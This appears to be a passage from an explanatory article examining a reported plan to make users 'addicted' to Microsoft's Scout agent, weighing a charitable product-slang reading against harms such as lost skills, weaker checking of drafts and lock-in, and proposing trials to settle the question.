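Read charitably, "addicted" was product slang meaning that users would miss the tool if it were gone. People say they are "addicted" to a television series without meaning that they need treatment, and the word is used just as loosely in technology. John Battelle, criticising addictive products at Battelle Media, listed "coders addicted to Claude code" alongside children addicted to chatbots, although a programmer who likes a coding tool and a child who can't put down a phone have very different problems.

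On this reading, the goal itself is ordinary. An accountant who couldn't do her job without spreadsheet software isn't ill, and the company that makes it has helped her. One of the two employees who spoke to 404 Media treated addictive software as the industry's normal goal.

One weakness in this defence, according to TheStreet's article in the Miami Herald, is that even companies whose apps compete for attention rarely describe their aims in clinical terms. That makes the word an odd choice for office software, especially if the team used it twice. But people repeat slang too, and the instructions under the heading are the strongest evidence in the published text for the charitable reading, which is probably what the team meant.

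### Harm without addiction

Critics can accept all of that and still object to the plan. Whatever the authors meant, a team that sets out to make people depend on a product before adding further features has a reason to count growing reliance as success, even where it does harm.

Lost skill is one such harm, though its importance depends on the task. Most people wouldn't mind losing the ability to find a meeting time across four time zones. Sorting an inbox by urgency is a more important skill, because it teaches a new manager which problems matter and who tends to raise them. The experiments make this worry reasonable, especially for people who are still learning, but they don't show that anyone using Scout has lost a skill.

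The comparison with spreadsheets is weaker for checking. A spreadsheet with the right formula gives the right total every time, so an accountant can safely stop adding up columns by hand. Scout is less reliable, and Microsoft's advice to treat everything it writes as a draft protects users only if they keep reading the drafts. The survey of knowledge workers and the Claude Code data suggest that people check an AI's work less as they come to trust it, at least step by step.

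Lock-in is the harm that depends least on the user's psychology. If a manager makes Scout part of the department's routine, a worker may have to keep using it even if she dislikes it. "Addicted" is a poor word for her, because she would gladly stop.

### What would settle it

More of the strategy document would help clarify what "addicted" meant. The charitable reading would be much more plausible if phase one measured success by hours saved or tasks finished, or if an earlier draft used "addicted" as an obvious joke. It would be less plausible if the team had set targets for daily use without checking whether the product helped, or had discussed making it harder to leave.

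Whether the agent harms users is a separate question that only evidence about users can answer. A trial could switch the agent off for some of them. If they soon returned to their old speed, that would support the comparison with ordinary software, but if they did worse than before they started using it, that would support the critics.

Microsoft could use a simpler test of how well people check drafts. With users' consent, it could put a wrong figure into a small share of draft reports and count how many people caught it in their first week and again after six months. If users caught 80 of 100 errors at first and 50 later, the number they missed would have risen from 20 to 50, even though retention and daily use might have looked excellent throughout.
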